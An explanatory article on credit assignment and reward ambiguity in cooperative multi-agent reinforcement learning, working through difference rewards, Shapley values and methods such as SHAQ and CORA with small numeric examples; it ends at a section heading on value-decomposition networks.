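# Reward Ambiguity and Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

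## What a team's reward leaves undecided

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, usually computer programs, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may control traffic signals, run parts of a factory or play on the same side in a game. Often the only feedback they get is a single number for the joint result, such as the factory's output or the final score. Nobody can tell from that number alone which agent produced the result or how much each agent should be rewarded. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent, or each moment, contributed. Reward ambiguity means that many different sets of individual rewards fit the same team goal or the same observed behaviour.

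### One learner, then several

With a single agent, the environment is at every moment in some state, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Its aim is the return: the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Many methods rest on the action-value, written $Q(s,a)$. This is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards follows its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Q-learning, the best-known way of estimating the action-values of the best policy, corrects the estimate a little after every step:

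$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. An agent with accurate values takes the action with the highest value. The estimates converge for a lone agent that sees the full state and explores enough. Convergence is no longer guaranteed when other agents are learning in the same environment, because the value of an action changes as they change their behaviour.

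Problems with several agents are usually modeled as Markov games. All agents act at once, and both the next state and each agent $i$'s reward, given by a function $R_i$, depend on their joint action. The reward functions can be related in any way. If they are all identical, the game is fully cooperative and the shared reward is called the team reward.

Agents in real teams rarely observe everything, so the cooperative literature mostly uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, states, actions and transition probabilities, one reward function for the whole team, and a private stream of observations for each agent. Each agent must choose its actions based only on its own history of observations and actions. Finding the best joint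 policy for a fixed number of steps takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a fully observed single-agent problem takes only polynomial time.

### Credit, design and inference

People often confuse three problems involving rewards. Credit assignment means determining how much an agent's action contributed to the result. Reward design means choosing each agent's reward so that the team learns to do well. Reward inference means observing the agents and working out which rewards would explain their behavior.

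Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents that gather resources on a grid and receive a small penalty for each time step. It is clear which agent collected each item, so assigning credit for the items is easy. But if each agent is rewarded only for the items it collects, an agent may earn more by first racing to the items near its teammate, which makes the whole task take longer. If the agents share the reward for every item, they do best by dividing the grid between them.

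Temporal credit assignment means working out which moments contributed to a reward. A chess program that receives +1 at the end of a won game has to spread that point over all its moves, since the last move was hardly the only cause. When several agents share a reward, there is also the problem of working out which agents contributed to it, called structural credit assignment. In another grid example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B collects one elsewhere. The team reward is +1, so A's learning rule strengthens the habit of walking away. The later literature calls this a spurious reward, meaning a reward for something a teammate did and that A could not observe. Long tasks with several agents have both problems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that systems in which one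 model directs several specialists have both as well.

### Two workers and ten points

A small example makes the ambiguity concrete. Two agents each either work or rest, once, and the team earns:

| | Second works | Second rests |
|---|---|---|
| First works | 10 | 6 |
| First rests | 2 | 0 |

When both work, the team earns 10. The first worker would have earned 6 alone, so we could credit it with 6 and the second with 4. The second would have earned 2 alone, so we could instead credit it with 2 and the first with 8. We could also divide the 10 in proportion to what each earns alone, which gives 7.5 and 2.5, or split it equally. Any split that gives $x$ to the first worker and $10-x$ to the second adds up to the team's reward.

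*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the team reward as a sum of parts, one for every subset of agents, where a subset's part arises only if all its members cooperate. For the two workers, the parts are 6 for the first alone, 2 for the second alone, and 2 more that arise only when both work. If one accepts resting as the natural baseline, only those last 2 points remain in dispute, and the table does not determine how to divide them. Halving them gives the workers 7 and 3, but an equal split is another convention that needs its own defence.

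The team's reward in the other cells must also be divided, and a split can lead to a worse team outcome even when the shares add up to the team's reward in every cell. Suppose the workers receive 5 points each when both work, and the second worker receives all 6 points when only the first works. If the first worker works, the second earns 5 by working and 6 by resting, so it rests, and the team gets 6 points instead of 10. Shares that add up therefore don't guarantee a good design, because an agent's behaviour depends on how its reward changes when its own action changes.

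### The free term

That observation points to a second and larger ambiguity. Take any one-step game and add to agent $i$'s reward a term $u$ that depends only on what the others do:

$$r_i'(a_i, a_{-i}) = r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + u(a_{-i})$$

The symbol $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. When agent $i$ compares two of its own actions, the same $u$ appears on both sides and cancels. Suppose both workers receive the full team reward, but the first also gains 100 whenever the second works and loses 50 whenever the second rests. If the second works, the first gets 110 for working and 102 for resting. If the second rests, the first gets −44 for working and −50 for resting. Working is still better by 8 in the first case and by 6 in the second, as before.

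*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls this free term the nonstrategic component of a game. An equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing only its own part. In one of the paper's examples, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Raising one player's payoff by 1 whenever the other picks a particular option leaves both equilibria unchanged. Infinitely many games share the same payoff differences between each player's own actions, and so have the same equilibria.

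The free term can contain the whole conflict between two agents. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Now suppose a team has a shared reward of 0 if both cooperate, 2 if exactly one defects and 3 if both defect. Adding 3 to each player's reward when the other cooperates, and subtracting 2 when the other defects, gives exactly the dilemma's payoffs. In a single round, two rivals in the dilemma therefore have the same incentives as two teammates who share the goal of defecting. An observer who sees only their choices cannot distinguish the two cases, however many independent rounds there are to watch. The free term does determine whether the players are well off at equilibrium, and Candogan and colleagues show that changing it can make a game's equilibria coincide with its efficient outcomes.

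All of this holds for one step. Over several steps the cancellation can fail, because the term depends on later states and teammates' later actions, which today's action may change. Suppose the two workers play for two days, and the second works on day one, then on day two copies the first worker's day-one action. The first worker receives the team reward, plus 15 whenever the second rests. Within a single day, the bonus doesn't change the first worker's best action. Over both days, working each day earns the first worker 10 + 10 = 20, while resting on day one and working on day two earns 2 + 6 + 15 = 23. The first worker therefore rests on day one, and the team's total falls from 20 to 8.

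*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example with two states. In one, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives nothing, whatever they do; in the other, the payments are reversed. Within each state, the rewards consist only of free terms, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one action over another. But the two actions together determine the next state, and each agent wants the state that pays it. For any fixed choice by A in its good state, B has a reply that moves play to the other state. The agents are in effect playing matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which no fixed choice is safe. Similarly, the multi-stage prisoner's dilemma in *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) keeps the one-shot reward table, but its long-run incentives no longer fit the "common reward plus free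 terms" form.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that the long-run game has the common-plus-free form if every state has it and actions do not affect which state comes next. The second requirement is strong, since actions affect later states in most interesting tasks. Potential-based shaping is a narrower kind of addition that does not need this requirement. It assigns each state a score $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at every step. The score added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so over a whole run the discounted additions sum to an amount that the agent's choices cannot change. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this shaping to reward each agent for completing its own assigned task, and relies on a 2011 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the shaping leaves the optimum unchanged.

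### Right in aim, but noisy

An alternative to dividing the team reward is to give every agent the full amount. Each agent then has the correct aim, because it can raise its own reward only by raising everyone's. In the two-worker table, each worker does better by working, whatever the other does.

Suppose the second worker is an independent learner, an agent that learns as if the other agents were part of its environment, and the first worker is still choosing at random. The second worker receives 10 or 2 when it works, an average of 6, and 6 or 0 when it rests, an average of 3. Working is better on average, but if the agent tries each action once, there is a one in four chance that it receives 2 for working and 6 for resting and wrongly concludes that resting is better.

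With two agents, a few more trials correct this. Larger teams need many more. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the team reward is a sum of parts, that each teammate's part varies independently by a typical amount of 3 points, and that the agent's own choice makes a difference of 3 points. With one teammate, the noise is as large as the effect. With a hundred teammates, it is ten times as large, because independent variations add up as the square root of their number, and the agent needs about a hundred times as many trials to see the effect equally clearly. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, also argue that in a bigger team most rewards have nothing to do with the individual agent, and Maisonhaute and colleagues describe credit becoming diluted. Neither group measured the effect of team size, so the rate calculated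 here depends on the assumptions above. The free term suggests a way to reduce the noise. Subtracting something that depends only on an agent's teammates from that agent's reward leaves its best choice unchanged and makes the signal clearer. Difference rewards, the subject of the next section, are based on this idea.

However, more trials do not always help. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied repeated games in which two agents share every reward, and found cases where the average reward is misleading. Their simplest game gives both agents a reward of 10 if they choose matching actions and 0 otherwise. With a teammate that picks at random, an independent learner values both of its actions at 5 and has no reason to prefer either. When the agents gradually shifted from exploring to using what they had learned, they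 quickly coordinated, settling on each of the two matching pairs in about half of the runs.

The second game adds a penalty $k$, zero or negative, for one kind of mismatch:

| | B's action 1 | B's action 2 | B's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's action 1 | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| A's action 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A's action 3 | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

If $k$ is −100 and B explores at random, A's first and third actions, the only ones that can lead to 10, average −30, while the safe middle action averages about 0.7. B faces the same averages, so both drift to the middle, and once one of them settles there, the other does best by staying. Claus and Boutilier conclude that convergence to the pair worth 2 is virtually assured. Against a uniformly random teammate, any $k$ below −8 is enough to make the middle action look best. Sunehag and colleagues later summarized the lesson of the 1998 paper as that independent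 learners cannot tell a teammate's exploration from chance in the environment. A's first action averages badly only because of what B happened to be trying, and A cannot detect this because it records only its own actions and the rewards.

Claus and Boutilier also proved that, if exploration fades out suitably, both independent learners and agents that observe each other's actions will almost surely settle into an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. In the simple matching game, the agents that could observe each other did only slightly better. They knew the value of every joint action, but they weighted those values by how often the teammate had played each action so far, which gave them nearly the same averages as the independent learners. The extra knowledge helped more when Claus and Boutilier changed how the agents explored. Agents that judged each action by the best result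 it could lead to, adjusted for the chance that the teammate would play along, reached one of the 10-point pairs every time in what the paper calls preliminary experiments. Claus and Boutilier saw little that could be done for independent learners.

One response is to hand all decisions to a central controller, which makes the team a single agent. But $N$ agents with ten actions each have $10^N$ joint actions, and the controller needs everyone's observations at every step. Sunehag and colleagues also saw one of two agents become "lazy" under such a controller. Another response, which Amato calls the most common approach in the field, is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning rule may use every agent's observations and actions, and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. This makes better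 credit assignment possible, since the learning rule can take into account what the teammates were doing when the reward arrived, but it does not determine how the team's result should be divided among the agents.

### When the others are opponents

In a purely competitive game, each agent has its own reward, and the rewards add up to a constant, often zero. There is no joint reward to divide, but each agent's reward still depends on what the others did. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper wins every round against one that always plays rock, but begins to lose when its opponent starts playing scissors. A falling reward may mean that an agent has got worse or that its opponent has got better, and an agent can improve steadily without its reward rising if its opponents improve too. The free term also applies here. If one player receives 5 extra whenever its opponent plays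 rock, the rewards no longer add up to a constant, but neither player has a reason to play a single round differently.

Many games fall between the two extremes, with rewards that partly agree and partly conflict. Agents that share a river and an orchard are an example discussed later. The designer's choice of rewards in such games can change how the agents play. Maisonhaute and colleagues cite 2017 experiments by Tampuu and others that varied only the rewards in the video game Pong. When the rewards were strictly opposed, the agents learned to angle shots off the walls, and rallies were shorter than under the other reward schemes.

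When teams compete, a shared reward for winning has both difficulties. Every member of the winning team receives the same reward, including any that did nothing useful, and the team's win rate depends as much on its opponents' skill as on its own.

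## Paying each agent for the difference it makes

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999), two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, considered large systems of learning agents with little or no central control, such as the routers of a communication network. The designer has one score for the whole system, which they called the world utility. This is the team reward, written $G$ from here on. They asked which individual rewards would lead to a high $G$ if each agent pursued only its own reward.

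Economists usually start from what people want and work out what society gets. Wolpert and Tumer wanted to start from the desired result and work out the incentives. They also noted that a software designer has more freedom than a regulator, because the designer writes the agent's whole reward, while a regulator can only add fines and subsidies to what people already want.

Individual rewards that add up to $G$ can still lead agents to act in ways that lower $G$. Their example is rush-hour traffic, where each driver's reward is how quickly that driver gets home and $G$ is the sum of these rewards. The road still jams because no driver's reward includes the delay that driver causes everyone else.

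Wolpert and Tumer asked for two other properties. The reward should be aligned with $G$ (they call this "factored"): if everyone else's actions stay fixed, any change of action that raises an agent's own reward also raises $G$. It should also be learnable, meaning that it responds strongly to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. A reward of $G$ itself is trivially aligned, but in a large team it is hard to learn from.

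### The bar problem

Their main test adapts the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur named after a bar in Santa Fe. In the version that physicists took up, an evening at the bar is worthwhile only if attendance stays below capacity, and everyone decides at once. Wolpert and Tumer gave 168 agents a choice of seven nights each week. A night with $x$ people contributes $x e^{-x/6}$ to the team reward, so with all nights counting equally

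$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{7} x_k\, e^{-x_k/6}$$

A night contributes most to $G$, 2.21, when six people attend. It contributes nothing when empty and only 0.44 when 24 people attend. Putting six people on each of the seven nights would take 42 agents, but there are 168. If they spread out evenly, with 24 on each night, $G$ is 3.08. The best arrangement puts six people on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The seventh night then contributes almost nothing, but $G$ rises to 13.24.

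The experiment compared three individual rewards:

| Reward | What an agent receives after a night with $x$ people |
|---|---|
| Uniform division | $e^{-x/6}$, an equal share of that night's value |
| Team reward | $G$, the value of all seven nights |
| Wonderful life | $x e^{-x/6} - (x-1)e^{-(x-1)/6}$, the night's value minus its value had the agent stayed at home |

The last name refers to Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have been like without him.

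In the best arrangement, an agent in the crowd of 132 receives practically nothing under uniform division, and it would receive 0.31 by moving to one of the good nights. The rest of the crowd has the same incentive, so the good nights fill up, and the agents have no reason to stop moving until every night has 24 people. Under the wonderful-life reward, the same move gives the agent −0.03, because a seventh person lowers the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. Its reward for staying in the crowd is practically zero, so it stays. The even spread, however, isn't stable under the wonderful-life reward. An agent that moves from one night of 24 to another raises its reward from −0.058 to −0.052, because an extra person does less harm on a more crowded night. This small gain allows a crowd to build up on one night.

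The agents were simple independent learners, in Claus and Boutilier's sense. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night. After attending a night, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it got. It chose nights at random, with a preference for high estimates that grew stronger over time. Wolpert and Tumer averaged 50 runs for each reward in two settings, one where all nights counted equally and one where only a single night counted.

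The agents reached the best arrangement with both the team reward and the wonderful-life reward, but the team reward took much longer. It took 1,250 weeks when one night counted, five times as long as the wonderful-life reward, and 6,500 weeks when all seven counted, more than 30 times as long. Uniform division did badly in both versions, and $G$ fell as the agents learned. In the version with one night, an agent always gets some reward for attending that night and none for attending any other, so everyone comes and the night becomes worthless. The team reward worked well in small groups but worse as they grew, while the wonderful-life reward's performance declined much less.

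The bar is a favourable case because the designer knows the formula for $G$ and one agent's choice hardly affects what the others do later. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, a shorter paper with the same set-up, describes the agents as interacting only through small effects on each other's rewards. Wolpert and Tumer also report simulations of a more practical task, data routing. Routers with a wonderful-life reward and imperfect information moved more data in total than routers that always knew the true shortest path. Some of these networks contained Braess' paradox, in which an added link slows everyone down, and the learning routers avoided it. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out another difficulty with giving each router the full team reward here, which is that every router would need to know the throughput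 of the entire network at every step.

### Why the subtraction helps

Later work calls the general form of this reward the difference reward. In the notation of the previous section,

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $c_i$ is a default action such as resting or staying at home. The subtracted term depends only on what the others do, so it is an instance of the free term $u(a_{-i})$ from the previous section and cancels when the agent compares its own actions. If the others don't change their actions, switching actions changes the agent's reward and the team's reward by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer prove a more general result that a reward is aligned exactly when, for any fixed behaviour of the others, it rises as $G$ rises. Infinitely many rewards meet this condition, so they looked for the one that is easiest to learn from.

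In the two-worker example, the team earns 10 if both work, 6 if only the first does, 2 if only the second does and 0 if neither does. With the team reward, a single trial of each action could mislead the second worker, since it could receive 2 for working and 6 for resting. With resting as the default, the second worker's difference reward for working is $10-6=4$ if the first worker works and $2-0=2$ if the first worker rests. Its difference reward for resting is always 0, so one trial of each action is enough to show that working is better.

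In the idealised team, where each member adds a separate part to the team reward, the subtraction removes the parts added by the agent's hundred teammates and leaves no noise. Most tasks don't separate this cleanly. In the bar problem, the wonderful-life reward still depends on how many others chose the same night, though not on attendance on the other six. Wolpert and Tumer define learnability as the ratio of a reward's sensitivity to the agent's own action to its sensitivity to everyone else's. With the agents spread evenly over seven equal nights, they estimate that the wonderful-life reward is about 11 times as learnable as $G$, although their formula gives closer to 23 times for 168 agents.

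Removing all the noise isn't always possible, or even desirable. Suppose $G$ is the product of two numbers, one chosen by each agent. An agent should choose a high number if the other's is positive and a low number if it's negative. A reward that ignored the other agent would be perfectly learnable, but it would favor the wrong choice half the time if the other's number were equally likely to be positive or negative.

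Difference rewards address the noise that teammates create, but they don't fix the averages that cause trouble in Claus and Boutilier's game with a large penalty. In that game, the safe action has the best average reward against a random teammate. If the safe action is the default, the subtraction lowers every action's average by the same amount, so the safe action still looks best by the same margin. The agents may now learn to play it safe sooner.

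### A simulator and a default

Computing an agent's difference reward requires knowing what $G$ would have been without that agent's action. This takes one line of arithmetic in the bar problem, but most tasks need a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and run again without the action, with one extra run for each agent.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes such a simulator. Eight agents, a mix of hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. At every step, the simulator replays the fire's spread without the water or fireline that one agent has just applied, using the same random events, and rewards the agent for the burning it prevented. The same learning algorithm ran with different rewards, over eight random seeds. The burn score (the burning time of each cell, capped and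 averaged over the map) was 26.6% with the shared team reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. In all eight seeds, difference rewards did better than both the team reward and a simpler local reward that counted the cells an agent had treated in or next to the fire.

When no simulator is available, the usual substitute is a model that predicts the team's return. Moghaddasi also tested this approach, using a learned counterfactual baseline (see the section on StarCraft), and it did no better than the shared reward. Four of the trained models explained about 90% of the variation in the team's return, yet the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replays. The difference between two predictions can be much smaller than the error in either, so a model may predict the team's return well and still badly misestimate an agent's contribution to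 it.

The other drawback is that the default has to be chosen. In a one-step problem, any fixed default preserves alignment, because the subtracted term is the same whichever action the agent takes, but the choice does change the size of the rewards. If "work" is the default, two workers who both work receive 0 each, and a second worker who rests while the first works receives $6-10=-4$. Working is still better by 4, but the zeros don't measure what each worker contributed. A poor default can even add noise. In the game that gives a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, with action 1 as the default, an agent that plays action 2 receives 10 or −10 depending on its teammate's action, while the team reward varies only between 10 and 0.

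In some tasks, an agent has no natural way to do nothing. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) introduced the aristocrat utility, which subtracts from the team reward its average over all the actions the agent might have taken. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a version that weights each action by its probability under the agent's current policy. If each worker works half the time, then when both work the first receives $10 - (10+2)/2 = 4$ and the second $10-(10+6)/2=2$. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions and uses a learned model to estimate the result.

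When a task has many steps, the designer also has to decide how much of the history to reset. Wolpert and Tumer prove alignment when the subtraction resets everything the agent's action influences, including later events and other agents' reactions. Resetting only the action can fail, as they showed with a version of the bar problem in which every "leader" has two "followers" that attend whatever night the leader picks. A reward that removes the leader but leaves its followers in place mismeasures the effect of the leader's choice, and the team does badly. They addressed this by tracking which agents' behaviour changed together and extending the reset to those agents.

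The wildfire rewards have this kind of gap. The replay covers a single step, so a crew that cuts a fireline well ahead of the fire earns nothing for it at the time. The crew earns nothing for it later either, because by then the line is in both versions of the replay. Difference rewards still beat the alternatives in that experiment, but the proof for one step doesn't guarantee that result.

### Dividing the ten points

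When both workers work and resting is the default, the difference rewards are $10-2=8$ for the first and $10-6=4$ for the second. They add up to 12, although the team earned only 10, because 2 of the team's points arise only when both work. Removing either worker would lose those 2 points, so both workers get full credit for them.

For training this does no harm. A reward is a number in a learning rule, and no one has to find the 2 missing points. It matters if the 10 is a real sum of money, or if somebody wants a statement of who contributed what. The best-known answer for that purpose comes from cooperative game theory, the part of game theory that studies groups and how they share what they earn. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that four requirements leave only one possible division:

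- The shares add up to what the whole group earns (efficiency).
- Two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same share (symmetry).
- An agent that never adds anything receives nothing (the dummy property).
- If a game is the sum of two games, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity).

The previous section divided the workers' points into 6 from the first worker alone, 2 from the second alone, and 2 that need both. We can treat each part as a separate game. In the 6-point game the second worker is a dummy, so the first gets all 6. By the same reasoning, the second worker gets its own 2 points. In the remaining game the workers are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them 1 point each. Additivity lets us sum these shares, which gives the first worker 7 points and the second 3. Symmetry requires the equal split of the last 2 points, which looked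 like a convention before. Anyone who dislikes the result has to reject one of the four requirements, and additivity is the least obviously fair.

The share that satisfies them, the Shapley value, can also be computed directly. Let $v(C)$ be what the team would earn if only the agents in the group $C$ acted and all others took the default. With $n$ agents in the full set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

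The bracket is what agent $i$ adds when it joins $C$, and the fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. If the first worker joins first, it adds 6 and the second then adds 4. If the second joins first, it adds 2 and the first then adds 8. The averages are again 7 for the first worker and 3 for the second. A difference reward uses only the term in which the agent joins last.

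Difference rewards need one extra evaluation of $G$ per agent, while computing the Shapley value exactly requires the worth of every group, unless the task has some structure that simplifies the sum. There are 256 groups for eight agents, about a million for twenty, and more than $10^{50}$ for 168. In practice, people average over a random sample of joining orders, including in recent work on teams of language models. The Shapley value also still requires a default, since $v(C)$ depends on what the agents outside $C$ are assumed to be doing.

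### When either worker would do

The difference reward and the Shapley value differ most when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose the team in the example instead earns 6 if anyone works, and both agents work. If either had rested, the team would still have earned 6, so both difference rewards are 0. The Shapley value gives each agent 3, the average of the 6 it adds when it joins first and the 0 it adds when it joins second.

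When both agents work and the team earns 6 points, a difference reward of zero for each is the correct incentive, because either could stop without lowering the team's score. Now suppose each working agent reduces that score by 1 point, perhaps by using fuel, so the team earns 5 points with one worker and 4 with two. If the first agent is already working, the second's difference reward is −1 for working and 0 for resting, so it rests, which is best for the team. Its Shapley value is 2 for working, the average of 5 and −1, and 0 for resting. An agent rewarded with its Shapley value would therefore work, lowering the team's score by a point.

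The bar problem is also a large-scale test of the Shapley value. If staying at home is the default, each night is a separate game in which the agents that attended are interchangeable and the rest are dummies. Because the Shapley value is additive and symmetric, it divides each night's value equally among the agents that attended. This is uniform division, the reward that did worst in Wolpert and Tumer's experiment.

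Shapley shares don't always mislead agents. In the original two-worker table, the first worker gets 7 or 6 for working, the second gets 3 or 2, and each gets 0 for resting, so both still work. But no rule can generally make each agent gain exactly what the team gains from its choices and also make the payments sum to $G$ in every cell. With two agents, the first condition means that the payments are $G + u_1(a_2)$ and $G + u_2(a_1)$. If these sum to $G$, then $G = -u_1(a_2) - u_2(a_1)$, so $G$ is a sum of one term per agent, with no term that depends on both agents' actions. The two workers' reward includes 2 points that depend on both actions, so no rule can meet both conditions for them.

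The difference reward, then, is better suited to setting incentives, and the Shapley value to dividing a fixed sum. Economics has a similar distinction. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, used in some auctions, charge each participant for its effect on the others and generally don't sum to zero. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) pairs these payments with the counterfactual baseline, and the Shapley value with credit assignment.

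Zero can be a bad signal in a different kind of task, one that gives a reward only when several agents act together. If a rescue needs two robots and only one has arrived, removing that robot changes nothing, so its difference reward is 0 and gives it no incentive to come. Moghaddasi describes a 2016 variant called D++ that adds imagined copies of the robot and measures how the score would change. The robot then gets credit for being half of a possible rescue. However, the alignment proof doesn't apply to D++, because the imagined copies depend on the robot's own action.

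### Learning with Shapley values

Shapley values can give bad incentives, but learning methods can build on them without simply using them as rewards. *SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea behind them to divide a team's action-value into one value per agent. Each agent then picks the action for which its own value is highest.

The theory starts from what an agent's action adds to the value of each possible coalition, averaged as in the formula above. The learner receives only the team reward and can't observe what smaller coalitions would have earned, so the algorithm instead adjusts the agents' values until their weighted sum matches the reward just received plus the discounted sum of their highest values in the next state. The weight is 1 for an agent that took the action with its highest current value. For any other agent, a neural network computes the weight from the values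 of randomly sampled groups of teammates. If all the weights were 1, this would be the method of Sunehag and colleagues, which the next section describes.

Wang and colleagues prove that the idealised procedure converges to the best joint policy, provided the weights stay within a certain bound. They also assume that any two groups with no members in common can achieve at least as much together as they would in total apart. The crowded bar violates this assumption, and so do the redundant workers, who earn 6 together but would earn 6 each on their own.

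They also claim that the Shapley values lie in the core, the set of divisions that give every group at least what it could earn alone, so no group gains by leaving. For the two workers, the core contains every split of the 10 points that gives the first between 6 and 8, and the Shapley value is in the middle. For the redundant workers, the core is empty, because each could earn 6 alone and there are only 6 points to share. The paper's assumption, as printed, doesn't rule out an empty core in larger teams. For example, if three agents earn 1 when at least two of them work, separate groups never lose by joining, as the assumption requires. But giving every pair the 1 it could earn alone would take at least 1.5 in total, and the team earns only 1. The classical result that puts the Shapley value in the core needs a stricter condition, that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as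 to any smaller group within it.

The algorithm can also differ from the Shapley value when all agents act optimally. It then assigns each agent an equal part of the team's value, which Wang and colleagues defend as extreme fairness. The two workers would get 5 each, but the Shapley values from their table are 7 and 3.

In the experiments, eight predators hunted eight prey on a small grid. Two predators that caught a prey together earned 10, and a predator that tried alone incurred a penalty. SHAQ learned the task at every penalty level tested, whereas several competing methods got worse as the penalty grew. The main paper also shows results on six harder maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles. SHAQ beat every competitor on five of these maps and lost to one on the sixth. Wang and colleagues also examined the credits SHAQ assigned to predators at a few selected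 moments. Two predators catching a prey had values of 4.29 and 4.06, two standing next to a prey without catching it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two far away had 2.47 and 2.84. The order is sensible, but without an independent measure of the true contributions, these few examples don't show that the numbers are accurate. A later thesis, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024), applied two related methods to voltage control in electricity networks.

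### Learning with the core

*CORA* (Ji, Xu and Wang, 2025), a more recent method, starts from the core. It addresses the case where one agent tries something good while a teammate tries something bad. Many algorithms adjust each agent's policy using an advantage, which is how much better a joint action turned out than the team's usual result in that state. If the advantage is negative, every agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did.

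In one of their examples, two agents each have a usual action and a new one, with these advantages:

| | Agent 1: usual | Agent 1: new |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: usual | 1 | 5 |
| Agent 2: new | −5 | −5 |

The best result combines agent 1's new action with agent 2's usual one. If both agents try their new actions, the team gets −5, and a shared advantage discourages both actions, even though agent 1's is part of the best result.

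CORA estimates an advantage for every coalition, which is the gain or loss that would have resulted if only its members had used their new actions. The credits must add up to the actual advantage, and each coalition's members should together receive at least that coalition's advantage, less a tolerance $\epsilon$ that the method is designed to keep small. Here agent 1 should receive at least $5-\epsilon$, agent 2 at least $-5-\epsilon$, and the two together −5. The smallest tolerance that allows this is 2.5, which gives agent 1 a credit of 2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5. Because agent 1's credit is positive, training now encourages its good move despite the bad result.

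The core can allow many different divisions of credit. If three agents earn 9 only when all three cooperate, giving all 9 to one of them satisfies every condition. Ji and colleagues therefore add the squared differences between the credits and their average to the quantity they minimise, which gives each agent 3. But with the two terms weighted equally, as printed in the paper, the credits in the earlier two-agent example become −2.25 and −2.75, and agent 1's good move is discouraged again. How far CORA protects a good move depends on how the implementation scales its advantages, because the objective squares the differences but not the tolerance. If all the numbers were ten times smaller, the credits would be 0 and −0.5, and agent 1's good move would not be discouraged.

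The paper also offers a proof that the credits encourage actions that raise the team's value, but the proof uses only the fact that the credits add up to the team's advantage. That fact can't be enough, because the previous section's bad split also added up in every cell, and the second worker still did better by resting.

Computing every coalition's advantage among $n$ agents takes $2^n$ evaluations of the learned value model, so CORA samples coalitions at random. A known result from learning theory implies that the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to $n$, if a small fraction of coalitions may receive less credit than they are due.

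Ji and colleagues tested CORA on random reward tables, including some with 5, 10 or 15 separate peaks surrounded by penalties. It learned faster and got higher rewards than the competing methods. They also tested it on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. CORA did best in four of the five tasks they name, and an algorithm called HAPPO was slightly ahead in the fifth. These comparisons measure how well the trained teams perform, not whether the coalition estimates are right. Moghaddasi's wildfire results give some reason to check those estimates, since CORA gets them from the same sort of learned model.

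## Learning to divide a team's value: the 2017 experiments by Sunehag and colleagues

The methods in the previous section start from a definition of an agent's credit, such as the difference it makes or its Shapley value, and then compute or estimate it. In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind instead assumed only that a team's action-value is roughly a sum with one term per agent, and they learned the terms by training on the team reward. Researchers call this approach value decomposition, and the 2017 version is the value-decomposition network, or VDN.

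### Lazy agents and spurious rewards

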